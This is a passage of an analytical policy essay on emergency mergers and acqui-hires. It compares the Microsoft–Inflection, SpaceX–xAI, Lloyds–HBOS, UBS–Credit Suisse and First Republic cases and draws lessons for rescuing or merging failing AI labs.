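The CMA also needed the deal to pass a size test. Inflection's British sales were too small, so the CMA used the alternative test, which required the companies to supply at least 25% of some product in the UK between them. Microsoft's Copilot and Inflection's Pi each had less than 5% of British visits to a selection of 14 chatbots in February 2024. The deal passed only because the CMA counted ChatGPT as Microsoft's, on the grounds that Microsoft could materially influence OpenAI. This raised the combined share to 60–70%.

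### Why the CMA cleared it

The CMA judged the deal's effect on competition by comparing it with what would have happened without the deal. Nobody proposed a different scenario, so the CMA used the conditions before the deal, with Inflection as an independent competitor. It therefore did not clear the deal on the ground that Inflection was failing, and the decision is not a precedent for rescuing a failing lab.

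The CMA cleared Microsoft's deal with Inflection because Inflection was a weak competitor. Pi ranked tenth of the 14 chatbots, far behind the ninth, and its share was not growing. In its internal documents, Microsoft regularly monitored other competitors but rarely mentioned Inflection. Inflection thought Pi's emotional intelligence set it apart, but several competitors said other chatbots had similar abilities, and many knew little about Inflection. Its plans to sell to businesses were at an early stage, and potential customers saw nothing special in them. On September 4, 2024, the CMA found no realistic prospect of a substantial lessening of competition and did not open an in-depth investigation.

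This was a sound decision about competition, but it relied mainly on evidence about users and sales. A small lab with a strong research team can affect race dynamics more than a popular chatbot can. The same reasoning would count against a deal for the staff of OpenAI or Anthropic, which competitors named among the leading developers.

### What other authorities did

Seven member states asked the European Commission to review the deal. All seven withdrew their requests after the EU's Court of Justice restricted such referrals in September 2024, according to a Commission statement published by IEU Monitoring (2024).

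Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, had previously thought it could not review such hiring under merger law, as Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Microsoft Inflection direct hiring as a new challenge for merger control* (2025) explains. It changed its position in *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024), but could not review this deal because Inflection did very little business in Germany. Chambers' *Merger Control 2025* (2025) summarises the authority's reasoning that highly qualified employees take a company's competitive potential with them to the buyer.

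Brazil's authority, CADE, took the longest. It opened an inquiry in August 2024 after reading what the CMA had published, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Administrative Council for Economic Defense opened investigation into Microsoft/Inflection transaction*. In May 2026 it ordered the companies to notify the deal even though their Brazilian sales were below the usual threshold. CADE cleared the deal without restrictions that July, some 28 months after the staff had moved, according to Baumert (2026) in *Brazil clears Microsoft-Inflection AI deal after Tribunal required notification*. CADE also closed its case on Google's deal with Character.AI, partly because so much time had passed, and opened inquiries into Google's deals with the AI companies Windsurf and Hume AI.

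The American agencies have not blocked or reversed any of these deals. News reports in June 2024 said the FTC was investigating whether Microsoft had structured the Inflection deal to avoid notification, but no lawsuit followed. In January 2026 Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, said the agency was beginning to examine whether companies were using such deals to get around merger review. WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026) describes officials' separate concern that the deals can cripple a young competitor even if nobody buys it.

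The Justice Department is investigating a much larger deal, in which the chipmaker Nvidia agreed in December 2025 to pay $17 billion for a non-exclusive licence to the technology of Groq, an AI chip start-up, and hired its founder and several executives. Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) says the department could fine Nvidia but is unlikely to undo the deal.

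### Do these deals escape review?

In February 2026, Democratic senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal called such deals "de facto" mergers. *Warren, Wyden, Blumenthal Call on Federal Regulators to Investigate Meta, Google, NVIDIA* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026) warns that the deals could raise prices and stifle innovation. In a letter, the senators asked federal regulators to block or reverse any that broke antitrust law.

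The British, German and Brazilian authorities all decided that merger law can cover these deals, and the American agencies can sue over an acquisition whether or not the companies had to report it. But the companies mostly avoid having to wait for a review before going ahead. By the time the CMA cleared the Inflection deal, the team had been at Microsoft for more than five months. If the CMA had objected, it could have restricted what Microsoft did with the licence, but it could hardly have made researchers return to Inflection.

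Defenders say these deals save teams and technology that would otherwise be lost. A participant whose name the CMA withheld made a similar argument to the regulator, saying that the Inflection team could continue its work with Microsoft's money while the rest of the company concentrated on business customers. A lab with high costs and few paying users might well have broken up without the deal. The argument is much weaker for Groq, which had raised $750 million three months before its deal.

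The rescue argument also conflicts with Microsoft's legal position. Microsoft did not save a team if it only hired individuals who happened to work at the same place. To save the team, it had to keep the people together and their projects going, which meant acquiring the working part of a business. That is why the CMA called the deal a merger.

Some employees may also be left behind. PYMNTS reports that Google licensed technology from Windsurf in 2025 and hired its chief executive and some of the staff. The employees who remained were lucky that another AI company, Cognition, bought the rest of Windsurf a few days later.

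### SpaceX and xAI

SpaceX's takeover of xAI was also quick, in this case because Elon Musk ran both companies. On February 2, 2026, SpaceX announced that it had already acquired xAI. It paid in shares, valuing SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. Each xAI share became about 0.14 of a SpaceX share.

xAI was not a failing firm. It had raised $20 billion the month before, but it was spending heavily, with reports putting its cash use at $7.8 billion in the first nine months of 2025. Authorities in several countries were also investigating its chatbot, Grok, for producing sexualised images of real people. The takeover gave xAI a richer parent, so it was closer to a founder refinancing one company with another than to a rescue by a competitor.

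No competition authority appears to have opened an in-depth review. US law exempts transfers between companies under the same control from notification. A person generally controls a corporation if they hold at least half the votes for directors. It isn't publicly clear whether the companies relied on that exemption. A review would probably have found little to object to, since a rocket company and an AI lab hardly compete.

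The takeover did nothing to ease the race between labs, because it did not reduce their number. It did concentrate power by putting a frontier lab, a social network and the leading rocket and satellite business in one company under one person. Merger control does little to address that kind of concentration.

xAI survived as a subsidiary, so its contracts, debts and published safety policies remained in place. Its people were less permanent. Two of its co-founders, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, left within two weeks.

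### What happens to safety commitments

Inflection's promises stayed with the company after its deal with Microsoft. Inflection was a public benefit corporation, and in July 2023 it was one of seven companies that made voluntary safety commitments at the White House, including outside testing of new models. In May 2024, after losing nearly everyone who had built its models, it signed further commitments on frontier models at a summit in Seoul.

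Little was lost in practice, because Microsoft had signed the same commitments. Much more could be lost in a similar deal for the staff of a leading lab. If Anthropic's researchers moved to a cloud company, Anthropic's trust would still elect most of Anthropic's directors but would have no say over the researchers' new work. If OpenAI's staff moved, its safety committee could still halt OpenAI's releases but not those of their new employer, and the assist clause would not apply to that employer.

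In a financial crisis, this may be an acceptable tradeoff. The deal can close before a lab runs out of cash, and the staff stay together at a company that can afford to test its models. It also leaves one fewer developer if the old lab stops trying to build the most advanced models, as Inflection did. In a control crisis, the same speed lets employees defeat a board that may have had good reasons for its actions, as happened when Microsoft offered to hire OpenAI's staff in 2023.

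A licence-and-hire deal is least suitable for a safety emergency. If a model is dangerous, a non-exclusive licence could give it to a second company while the first kept it. The people who know its faults best would also move to the second company, leaving the first less able to fix them.

A careful board would still have some bargaining power because, although it can't stop its staff from leaving, only the company can license its models and waive its claims. It could refuse to do either unless the buyer adopted the lab's testing rules or gave an independent committee the power to delay releases. The published description of Inflection's agreements includes no such condition, although the CMA blacked out many of the terms.

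## Lloyds and HBOS in 2008

Some governments can approve a merger that harms competition if they think another public interest matters more. The British government used this power, called a public-interest override, in October 2008 to let Lloyds TSB buy HBOS, a failing bank with almost twice its assets.

HBOS was formed in 2001 by the merger of Halifax, a mortgage lender, and Bank of Scotland. It lent much more than its customers deposited, and it borrowed the difference on financial markets, often for short periods. Such borrowing became nearly impossible after the American investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on September 15, 2008. HBOS had to find an unexpected £12.5 billion in the following week, according to *The failure of HBOS plc* (2015), an inquiry by the British financial regulators FCA and PRA. Lloyds and HBOS announced the takeover on September 18.

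### How the government approved the merger

The business secretary, John Hutton, intervened the same day. Under the Enterprise Act 2002, ministers could take over a merger decision only if it raised one of a few listed public interests, and financial stability was not on the list. But the act let Hutton use a ground he thought should be listed, as long as he then asked Parliament to add it. Parliament agreed, and the new ground took effect on October 24.

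On that day the Office of Fair Trading (OFT), which carried out the first-stage review of British mergers, gave the minister its report, *Anticipated acquisition by Lloyds TSB plc of HBOS plc* (2008). The OFT found a realistic prospect that the merger would substantially lessen competition, a standard that can be met by a chance below 50%. It was concerned about personal current accounts, mortgages and, mainly in Scotland, banking for small businesses. The merged bank would have 33% of current accounts in Great Britain, 14 points of it from the merger, and the HHI would rise by almost 500 to 1,950. Such a merger would be presumed illegal under the current American guidelines.

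Lloyds offered no remedies, such as selling branches. The two banks asked the OFT to apply the failing-firm defence flexibly, but the OFT refused to apply it because it thought the government would never have let HBOS collapse. It expected that, without the merger, the state would support HBOS for a while and then leave it independent or sell it to a buyer that raised no competition concerns. Similarly, an AI lab that a government would certainly rescue couldn't claim that it would leave the market without a merger, so the merger would need an override instead.

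Peter Mandelson, who had replaced Hutton, had to accept the OFT's findings on competition. As the government told Parliament in Hansard (2008), he also had to treat any harm to competition as against the public interest unless a relevant ground justified it. The Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the banking regulator, all advised him that financial stability was such a ground. On October 31 Mandelson cleared the merger without sending it to the Competition Commission for an in-depth inquiry, which would have taken about 24 weeks.

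Six people in Scotland, calling themselves the Merger Action Group, challenged the decision on November 28. They argued that the government had decided long before Mandelson looked at the evidence. On the day of the announcement, the chancellor, Alistair Darling, had said on the radio that "we will waive the competition requirements", although only the business secretary had the power to do so.

The Competition Appeal Tribunal dismissed the challenge on December 10 in *Merger Action Group v Secretary of State for Business* (2008). The tribunal could consider only whether the decision was lawful, not whether it was wise. It found no evidence that Mandelson had acted on orders, since he had taken advice on both competition and stability and had told the House of Lords that he had an open mind. The ruling was probably legally correct, but it is hard to imagine the government changing course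 after what Darling had said.

Lloyds completed the takeover on January 16, 2009, four months after announcing it. HBOS could not have survived those four months without emergency loans from the Bank of England. It turned to the Bank on October 1, 2008, and the loans, which the Bank kept secret, peaked at £25.4 billion in November.

### What the merger cost

HBOS made a pre-tax profit of £5.5 billion in 2007 and a loss of about £11 billion in 2008. From 2008 to 2011 it recognised £52.6 billion of losses on loans and investments, mostly from lending to businesses and property developers in Britain, Ireland and Australia. The FCA and PRA concluded that it could not have survived without Lloyds and the government. In the months before the merger, the FSA had thought HBOS's main problem was a shortage of cash. A parliamentary commission later concluded that the bad loans and investments would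 have made HBOS insolvent even without the cash shortage (*Failure of HBOS linked to “colossal failure of senior management”*, UK Parliament, 2013).

Lloyds had little time to discover this. Its chief executive, Eric Daniels, told MPs in February 2009 that Lloyds would normally have done three to five times as much checking before a purchase. In October 2008 Lloyds cut its offer by 27%, from 0.83 of a Lloyds share for each HBOS share to 0.605, but the losses turned out to be far larger than the new price allowed for.

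The two banks raised £17 billion of new capital by selling shares that the government had promised to buy if nobody else did. According to Ireland's competition authority, the CCPC (2017), the state was projected to own 43.5% of the merged bank if existing shareholders bought none of the shares. Hardly any did, and the state ended up with about 43%. The International Business Times puts the total bailout at £20.5 billion. By the time the government sold its last shares in May 2017, it had received about £21.2 billion, including dividends, which was a small gain before counting the cost of borrowing the money for eight years.

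About 5,800 Lloyds shareholders sued the bank and five former directors over what they had been told before voting for the merger on November 19, 2008. In 2019 the High Court agreed that the directors should have disclosed HBOS's emergency loans and a large loan facility from Lloyds. The shareholders still lost, because they had not proved that the information would have changed the result of the vote.

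The directors faced a dilemma because news of the emergency loans could have set off a run on HBOS. A listed lab such as Anthropic could face a similar one. Under Nasdaq's rules, it would generally need a shareholder vote to buy a rival by issuing new shares equal to 20% or more of its existing ones. Its shareholders would want to know about any serious security flaw at the other lab, but publishing the details could help attackers.

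### Whether there was a better way to save HBOS

The best argument for the merger is that there was no good alternative in mid-September. The FSA told the OFT that no other credible bidder existed, and the government did not announce its general rescue plan for banks until October 8. HBOS held about £258 billion of customers' deposits, so its collapse could have started runs on other banks. The Bank of England thought the merger announcement had stopped confidence in HBOS from falling further. That view is only partly convincing, because HBOS needed emergency loans less than two weeks later.

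The argument is weaker for October 31, when Mandelson made his decision. By then the government had a plan to put capital directly into banks and was about to take a majority stake in the Royal Bank of Scotland. Alex Salmond, Scotland's first minister, therefore asked for the merger to be reconsidered. The Treasury, the Bank and the FSA replied that HBOS needed both the capital and the merger. But the government had offered HBOS the capital only on condition that it merged, so the government was partly responsible for the lack of an alternative. Cancelling the deal would also have been risky, because investors had been counting on it for six weeks.

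Nationalisation was a realistic option. The government had nationalised the bank Northern Rock in February 2008, and in September it took over the mortgages of another lender, Bradford & Bingley, and sold its deposits and branches to Santander. Doing something similar with HBOS would have protected Lloyds and preserved a future competitor. But taxpayers would have borne all of HBOS's losses, whereas the merger put a large part of them on Lloyds's shareholders.

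HBOS's losses nearly overwhelmed Lloyds. In March 2009 Lloyds agreed in principle to insure £260 billion of assets with the state, most of them from HBOS. It left the scheme in November by raising £13.5 billion from shareholders and paying the government a £2.5 billion fee. Without HBOS, Lloyds would probably have needed much less public money, though it might still have needed some because the recession hurt every British bank.

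On balance the merger was a defensible gamble in September and a poor choice by the end of October, when the state could have rescued HBOS without putting Lloyds at risk. This judgement relies on hindsight, because nobody knew in October how bad HBOS's loans were.

The authorities were also bad at judging which banks were strong enough to rescue others. As late as September 12, 2008, the FSA's preference was for HBOS to take over Bradford & Bingley. On September 28, three days before HBOS itself needed emergency loans, the FSA still considered it one of only two credible bidders for part of Bradford & Bingley's business. A government looking for a sound buyer for a troubled AI lab would have the same problem, with much less experience inspecting labs than banks.

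### Selling branches afterwards

Lloyds had received state aid, so in November 2009 the European Commission gave it four years to sell a business with at least 600 branches and 4.6% of the British current-account market. Lloyds agreed to sell 632 branches to the Co-operative Bank, which pulled out in April 2013 and soon revealed a £1.5 billion shortfall in its own capital. Lloyds then turned the branches into a separate bank called TSB. It sold some of TSB's shares on the stock market in 2014 and the rest to the Spanish bank Sabadell in 2015.

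The sale of TSB undid perhaps half of the increase in concentration. If a bank with 33% of the market splits off 4.6 percentage points as an independent competitor, the HHI falls by 2 × 28.4 × 4.6, or about 261. The merger had raised it by almost 500. Customers waited more than six years for that reduction. In July 2025 Santander agreed to buy TSB, which would end TSB's independence.

A later sale would be a poor remedy for a merger of AI labs. The merged lab could sell a copy of a model, but the buyer would also need researchers and computing capacity to develop the next one. And if the labs merged to reduce the number of developers racing each other, creating a new one would defeat that purpose. Authorities could instead require the merged lab to sell its consumer apps and license its models to the buyer. That would restore some competition for customers without starting another research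 programme.

### Whether a minister could approve a merger for AI safety

No British, EU or US statute appears to contain a public-interest ground for approving a merger because it would make AI safer.

The UK comes closest. The Enterprise Act currently lets ministers intervene in mergers on grounds of the media, financial stability and the ability to deal with public health emergencies. Ministers added the last of these in June 2020. A minister could try to add AI safety in the same way and, if the process took as long as it did in 2008, could clear a merger in about six weeks. Consumer Focus, a consumer group, warned the OFT in 2008 that the HBOS exemption might set a precedent for other sectors. The minister would need convincing evidence, probably from the government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models but has far less experience of supervision than the Bank of England.

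The National Security and Investment Act 2021, which covers AI companies, also lets a minister direct the CMA not to act against a merger if that is necessary to deal with a national security risk. A minister could plausibly use this power if a lab was about to lose control of a model that helps people attack computer networks, but its use would be harder to justify if the only worry was that competition makes labs careless.

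In the EU, the Commission decides on large mergers, and no minister can overrule it to approve one. National governments can protect interests such as public security, but only by blocking a merger or attaching conditions to it. Germany's economy minister can approve a merger that the Bundeskartellamt has prohibited if an overriding public interest justifies it, and that ground is broad enough to include AI safety. But this power does not cover mergers that the Commission reviews, which would include a merger of two leading labs.

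American bank regulators can approve a merger if its benefits to the community clearly outweigh the harm to competition, but no such rule exists for AI companies. The president cannot exempt a merger of two American labs from the Clayton Act. The federal agencies could choose not to sue, but state attorneys general and injured competitors could still sue. The Supreme Court confirmed in *California v. American Stores* (1990) that a court can break up a merger at a state's request, even after the FTC has settled with the companies.

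### What a careful lab might take on

In an ordinary merger, the buyer becomes responsible, directly or through a subsidiary, for the other company's debts, contracts and lawsuits. A troubled lab might have computing contracts it could no longer afford and claims from authors or from the families of users who had died. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims over pirated books. A buyer could avoid many of these costs by buying the lab's assets out of bankruptcy, but it would risk losing the lab's staff.

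A buyer would find it harder to leave security flaws behind. The hotel company Marriott bought its competitor Starwood in 2016 and discovered two years later that hackers had been inside Starwood's reservation system since 2014. The hackers had reached about 339 million guest records, and Britain's data protection regulator fined Marriott £18.4 million. Intruders in an acquired lab's network might have copied its model weights before the sale, and connecting the two labs' systems could give them access to the buyer's weights too. OpenAI was slow to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own models, so a buyer with only a weekend to inspect another lab could easily miss something similar.

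The staff might also resist the buyer's practices. The FCA and PRA found that the people at HBOS who had made the corporate loans were reluctant to admit that the loans were going bad, and that the team that dealt with bad loans could not keep up. A careful lab that bought a troubled one would have to rely on the troubled lab's researchers to explain how their models behaved, even if those researchers thought the buyer's safety tests were a waste of time. If the troubled lab were much larger than the buyer, as HBOS was, its staff could outnumber the buyer's and make the buyer's rules hard to enforce.

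The buyer could ask for a government guarantee against unexpected losses, as UBS received when it bought Credit Suisse in 2023, but compensation would not recover stolen weights. It would be safer to keep the two labs' networks and models separate until outside experts had checked them. Once the merger closed, the buyer could also pause the troubled lab's training runs.

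## UBS and Credit Suisse in 2023

UBS, the largest bank in Switzerland, agreed to take over the second largest, Credit Suisse, on Sunday, March 19, 2023. The Swiss authorities approved the merger the same day, whereas British ministers had needed six weeks to clear Lloyds's purchase of HBOS. The Swiss government also used emergency powers to cancel the shareholder votes. Six weeks later, when First Republic, a smaller bank, failed in the United States, American authorities closed it and auctioned its business.

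### The run on Credit Suisse

Scandals and losses had weakened Credit Suisse for years. In October 2022 a journalist's tweet about a large bank collapsing set off rumours, and customers withdrew more than CHF 100 billion, according to the Swiss Parliamentary Investigation Committee's *Conduct of federal authorities in the context of the Credit Suisse crisis* (2024). The bank survived until March 2023, when the failure of Silicon Valley Bank in California made depositors elsewhere nervous. On March 15, Credit Suisse's largest shareholder, the Saudi National Bank, ruled out investing more.

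The Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, later published the withdrawals and the central bank's loans for that week in FINMA's *Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis* (2023):

| March 2023 | Withdrawals (CHF billion) | New central bank loans (CHF billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 13 | 1.6 | – |
| Tuesday 14 | 2.7 | – |
| Wednesday 15 | 13.2 | – |
| Thursday 16 | 17.1 | 48 |
| Friday 17 | 10.1 | 20 |

On Wednesday, FINMA and the central bank publicly confirmed that Credit Suisse met its capital and liquidity requirements. Without Friday's loan, it would have been insolvent by midday. A bank can meet its requirements and still become insolvent within days because it lends money for years, while its depositors can ask for their money back at any moment. By Sunday morning, Credit Suisse estimated that it needed about CHF 100 billion in cash to open normally the next day.

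### The Sunday package

The Federal Council, Switzerland's seven-member government, issued an emergency ordinance on Thursday and extended it on Sunday. The final package had five parts:

- UBS paid about CHF 3 billion in its own shares. That came to CHF 0.76 for each Credit Suisse share, which had closed at CHF 1.86 on Friday.
- The ordinance let the banks merge without the shareholder votes that Swiss law ordinarily requires, at UBS as well as at Credit Suisse.
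- On FINMA's orders, Credit Suisse wrote its Additional Tier 1 (AT1) bonds, with a face value of CHF 16.5 billion, down to zero. Banks issue these bonds to investors who accept that they may lose everything in a crisis.
- The central bank made up to CHF 250 billion of loans available, and the government guaranteed CHF 100 billion of that. Credit Suisse had borrowed CHF 168 billion by the end of March.
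- The government promised to cover up to CHF 9 billion of losses on a set of assets that were hard to value, once UBS had borne the first CHF 5 billion.

UBS paid much less for Credit Suisse than the bank's market value at the end of 2022, which was CHF 11 billion, or about a quarter of its book value. UBS later recorded an accounting gain of nearly $29 billion, and it gave up the government's loss guarantee in August 2023 without using it. But UBS had only days to inspect a group of more than 1,100 companies, and Lloyds had also thought it was buying HBOS cheaply.

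The treatment of the AT1 bonds was more controversial. In an ordinary bankruptcy, shareholders lose everything before bondholders lose anything. Here Credit Suisse's shareholders received CHF 3 billion and the AT1 bondholders received nothing.

The merger was also better prepared than it looked. After the October run, FINMA told Credit Suisse to prepare for an emergency sale and to set up a data room, a secure store of documents for a buyer to inspect. The bank complied only after FINMA intervened repeatedly. The preparations showed that UBS was the only realistic Swiss buyer if the sale had to happen quickly. Two AI labs that started talking on a Saturday, as OpenAI and Anthropic may have done, would have no such preparations to rely on.

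### Why the authorities did not close the bank

After 2008, Switzerland passed laws so that it could deal with a failing bank through resolution, in which an authority closes or restructures the firm in an orderly way and may sell it. The documents for resolving Credit Suisse were ready to sign on March 19. FINMA would have wiped out the shares and the AT1 bonds, converted other bonds into new shares and replaced the chair of the board. This would have given the bank about CHF 73 billion of new capital, but it would still have needed state loans.

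FINMA had three main reasons for preferring the merger. It expected that a trusted buyer would restore confidence immediately. Nobody had ever restructured a global bank through resolution. And if the merger failed, the bonds that a resolution would have used up would still be there to protect creditors, whereas a failed resolution would have left only bankruptcy. The third reason is the most persuasive, because it would hold even if resolution had been quite likely to work. The government also considered nationalising Credit Suisse, but that would have made the state responsible for all the bank's risks.

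The decision left doubts about whether any authority would dare to use such a plan. Credit Suisse had earned full marks for its resolution planning only months earlier, according to Al Arabiya's *Credit Suisse crisis shows lessons to learn, Swiss watchdog says* (2023). UBS (2026) cites independent analyses suggesting that a resolution would have worked, but it has an interest in this argument because it is trying to persuade parliament that the existing rules are strict enough.

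### Who reviewed the effect on competition

Switzerland's Competition Commission normally reviews mergers, without considering public interests other than competition. However, if FINMA considers a bank merger necessary to protect creditors, it takes the commission's place and can put creditors' interests first (Dietrich, Stäuber and Bratvogel, *Merger Control 2026*, 2026). FINMA can also let the banks complete the merger at any stage of the review, according to Chambers. It therefore approved the merger on March 19 and studied the effects on competition afterwards.

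The commission still gave FINMA an opinion. According to finews.asia's *CS Integration*, the commission had serious concerns in September 2023. When FINMA published the opinion, The Swiss Times' *ComCo sees indications of a dominant market position* (2024) reported that the commission saw signs that UBS had become dominant and wanted the merged bank's fees and prices closely monitored.

FINMA closed the review in June 2024 without imposing conditions. In *Merger of UBS and CS* (2024), it accepted that UBS had become stronger in some parts of the market but found that the merger would not eliminate effective competition in any of them. The two authorities may have agreed on the facts. Under Swiss law, dominance justified intervention only if it could also eliminate effective competition, which is harder to show than the harm that American or EU law requires.

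A more basic weakness of the arrangement was that FINMA was judging the consequences of its own decision. By June 2024, it would also have been very late to order a remedy such as selling Credit Suisse's Swiss business, which UBS merged into its own less than two weeks later.

Swiss emergency law could not bind foreign authorities, so UBS needed approvals abroad before it could complete the takeover. FINMA briefed the foreign authorities on Sunday evening, and several published supportive statements before Asian markets opened. The US Federal Reserve approved the takeover in April and the European Commission in May, and the merger took legal effect on June 12. Loans from the Swiss National Bank kept Credit Suisse open for the 12 weeks between the announcement and the merger, and withdrawals slowed sharply once customers knew that UBS was taking over.

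UBS and Credit Suisse had to announce their merger urgently, but they could complete it later. For an AI lab in a financial crisis, a similar announcement might be enough to reassure customers and suppliers. It would help much less in a safety emergency, because the buyer could not lawfully order the other lab to stop a training run until the merger closed.

### The inquiry and the court ruling

The parliamentary inquiry published its findings in December 2024, after 79 hearings. It blamed Credit Suisse's managers for the crisis and credited the authorities with preventing a global one (Swiss Parliament, 2024). But it criticised earlier decisions, including the government's delay in creating a public guarantee for central bank loans. Other financial centres had introduced such guarantees soon after an international recommendation in 2016, while the Federal Council had to create one by emergency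 ordinance during the run.

The other criticism was of FINMA, which in 2017 had granted Credit Suisse's parent company a "regulatory filter" that cancelled out the effect of a coming change in how companies had to value their subsidiaries. Calculated without the filter, the parent's capital ratio fell from 10% in late 2019 to 5% by the autumn of 2022, far below the legal minimum. The Parliamentary Investigation Committee concluded that the filter had hidden the company's true condition when it might still have been able to raise money.

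The inquiry also considered the use of emergency law lawful, as The Swiss Times' *Parliamentary committee calls for lessons to be learned from emergency merger* (2024) reported. Less than a year later, a court disagreed about one important part of it. On October 1, 2025, Switzerland's Federal Administrative Court revoked FINMA's order to write off the AT1 bonds. The Federal Administrative Court's *Unlawful write-off of AT1 capital instruments* (2025) summarises its reasons:

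- The bonds' terms allowed a write-off only after certain events, and none had happened. Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements, and the state's help had only provided it with cash.
- Taking away property on this scale needed a clear basis in a statute, and there wasn't one.
- The article that the government had added to its ordinance that Sunday was itself unconstitutional.

The ruling did not undo the merger, and the court has not yet decided whether to reverse the write-off. FINMA (2025) said it would appeal to the Federal Supreme Court. The administrative court then suspended the roughly 360 other cases until the Supreme Court rules. Bondholders have also sued in New York, and investors have sent Switzerland at least five notices of dispute under investment treaties, according to DLA Piper (2025).

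The Reuters columnist Proud (2025) points out that UBS might have to pay the bondholders if they win, even though the government and FINMA made the decision. A lab that bought a rival under an emergency order would run the same risk. The order could protect the deal at first, but a court might rule years later that some of the people who lost money must be repaid.

### The dispute over UBS's size

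UBS now has assets worth roughly twice Switzerland's annual economic output. Reuters' *Factbox-Swiss findings on the Credit Suisse collapse* (2024) reports that the inquiry told the government to take the bank's size into account. The resulting dispute has mostly been about how UBS should finance its foreign subsidiaries. If a subsidiary loses value, the Swiss parent's capital shrinks, which is part of what went wrong at Credit Suisse.

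In April 2026 the Federal Council proposed that the parent bank back its foreign subsidiaries fully with core capital, which is essentially shareholders' money, as the Federal Department of Finance's *Implementation of too-big-to-fail measures* (2026) explains. Current law requires it to cover only 45%. UBS would have seven years to adjust, according to Mondaq. A parliamentary committee preferred a softer version in which UBS could cover up to half with AT1 bonds. The government had opposed an earlier proposal of this kind because it thought such bonds absorb losses too poorly, according to Business Day (2026).

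The Swiss upper house voted 29 to 16 in September 2026 for a 90% capital requirement for foreign subsidiaries, according to trend.at's *UBS-Niederlage in Kapitalstreit in Schweizer Parlament* (2026). UBS estimates that this would add about $16 billion to the core capital it needs, EconoTimes' *Swiss Lawmakers Advance 90% Capital Proposal for Foreign Subsidiaries* (2026) reported. The lower house's economic committee also backed 90% on November 24, by a narrow majority according to Bilanz's *Nationalratskommission bestätigt dickeren UBS-Kapitalpuffer* (2026).

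UBS replies that Credit Suisse's problem was the exemptions it received, not low requirements, according to WealthBriefing (2026). The inquiry's findings about the filter partly support this. But even if UBS is right, the merger created another problem. UBS was the only Swiss bank big enough to rescue Credit Suisse in 2023, and no Swiss bank is big enough to rescue UBS. Emergency mergers between leading AI labs would likewise reduce the number of potential rescuers, and the government would have to negotiate safety rules with a company it could not easily let fail.

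### First Republic

First Republic, a San Francisco bank with about $229 billion of assets, also lost its depositors' confidence in March 2023. Regulators collected bids for it over the last weekend of April. On Monday, May 1, California's regulator closed the bank and appointed the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) as receiver, which gave the FDIC control of it (New Hampshire Banking Department, *First Republic Bank closed, JPMorgan Chase Bank, National Association assumes all deposits*, 2023). The same day, the FDIC sold most of First Republic to JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank.

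The FDIC insures deposits using a fund that banks pay into. By law, it must ordinarily choose the solution that costs this fund least (the least-cost test). It can depart from the test only if a bank's failure threatens the whole financial system, and the ABA Banking Journal (2023) reports that the FDIC did not use that exception here. JPMorgan took on $92 billion of deposits, acquired $173 billion of loans and $30 billion of securities, and paid the FDIC $10.6 billion.

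The FDIC also agreed to bear 80% of losses on home loans for seven years and on commercial loans for five, and lent JPMorgan $50 billion, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *FDIC Announces that JPMorgan Chase Assumes All Deposits of Failed First Republic*. JPMorgan did not take over the bank's corporate debt or preferred stock. The FDIC (2023) initially estimated the cost to the insurance fund at about $13 billion and said it would determine the final figure when the receivership ends. The failure of Silicon Valley Bank had cost the fund about $20 billion, according to Fortune (2023).

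Two special rules made the sale to JPMorgan possible. American law forbids a bank from buying another if the combined bank would hold more than 10% of the country's deposits. JPMorgan was already above that limit, but the law exempts purchases of failing banks. Bank regulators can also approve a merger immediately to prevent a probable failure, and once such a merger has closed, it is almost impossible to challenge under the antitrust laws.

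| | Credit Suisse | First Republic |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Existing banking and competition law, plus an ordinance written that week | Existing law |
| Choice of buyer | Negotiation with one bank | Auction |
| Shareholders | Received CHF 3 billion in UBS shares | Lost their investment |
| Public support | Central bank loans and state guarantees | Insurance fund, shared losses and a loan |
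| Competition | Regulator approved first and reviewed later | Exempt from the deposit cap |

The American process was fairer and gave investors less to sue over, largely because Congress had decided years earlier who would lose money and in what order. First Republic was also a far easier case, with less than half of Credit Suisse's assets and almost no foreign business. In both countries the largest bank became larger, because the authorities were trying to limit immediate losses.

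A least-cost test would work badly for AI labs. It favours the highest bidder, which would often be a rival lab hoping to remove a competitor. Like the failing-firm defence, it also does not cover how carefully each bidder would handle the failed lab's models, so a resolution law for labs would need a separate safety requirement for bidders.

### What governments could do for a failing lab

These rescues depended on four things, and no Western government appears to have all of them for AI labs:

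| | Banks | AI labs |
|---|---|---|
| A supervisor with current knowledge | FINMA had about 40 staff supervising UBS and Credit Suisse | US and British institutes test models, mostly by agreement; the EU can demand documents and access to models |
| Power to seize the firm | The FDIC and FINMA both have it | No standing power in the US, Britain or the EU |
| Public money | Central bank loans and deposit insurance | Possible, but usually only after a vote by the legislature |
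| A law that shortens merger review | Special rules for failing banks | No special rule for labs, only general exceptions in the EU and Britain |

Knowledge of the labs would take the longest to build. FINMA carried out 108 on-site reviews at Credit Suisse between 2018 and 2022 and found 382 problems for the bank to fix, but it still could not get the bank to change enough. The institutes that test AI models know a lot about what the models can do, but they don't monitor a lab's cash, contracts and resignations, where a financial crisis would first show.

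A government could get the power to seize a lab more quickly. In April 2025, the British Parliament passed a law in one day letting ministers take over the running of steelworks, because the owner of British Steel was about to let its last blast furnaces go out. In the United States, the president would probably need authority from Congress, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) that President Truman could not seize steel mills without it, even during a war. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission order a developer to withdraw a model from the market, but it doesn't let the Commission take over the developer. China's government could probably take control of a lab regardless of its statutes.

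In the United States, the main obstacle to rescuing a lab with public money is legal. Since 2010, the Federal Reserve has been allowed to make emergency loans to non-banks only through programmes open to many borrowers, so it could not lend to a single lab as the Swiss central bank lent to Credit Suisse. Congress could fund a rescue, but it would have to agree to help a company whose investors are among the richest in the world.

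### Why a lab is not a bank

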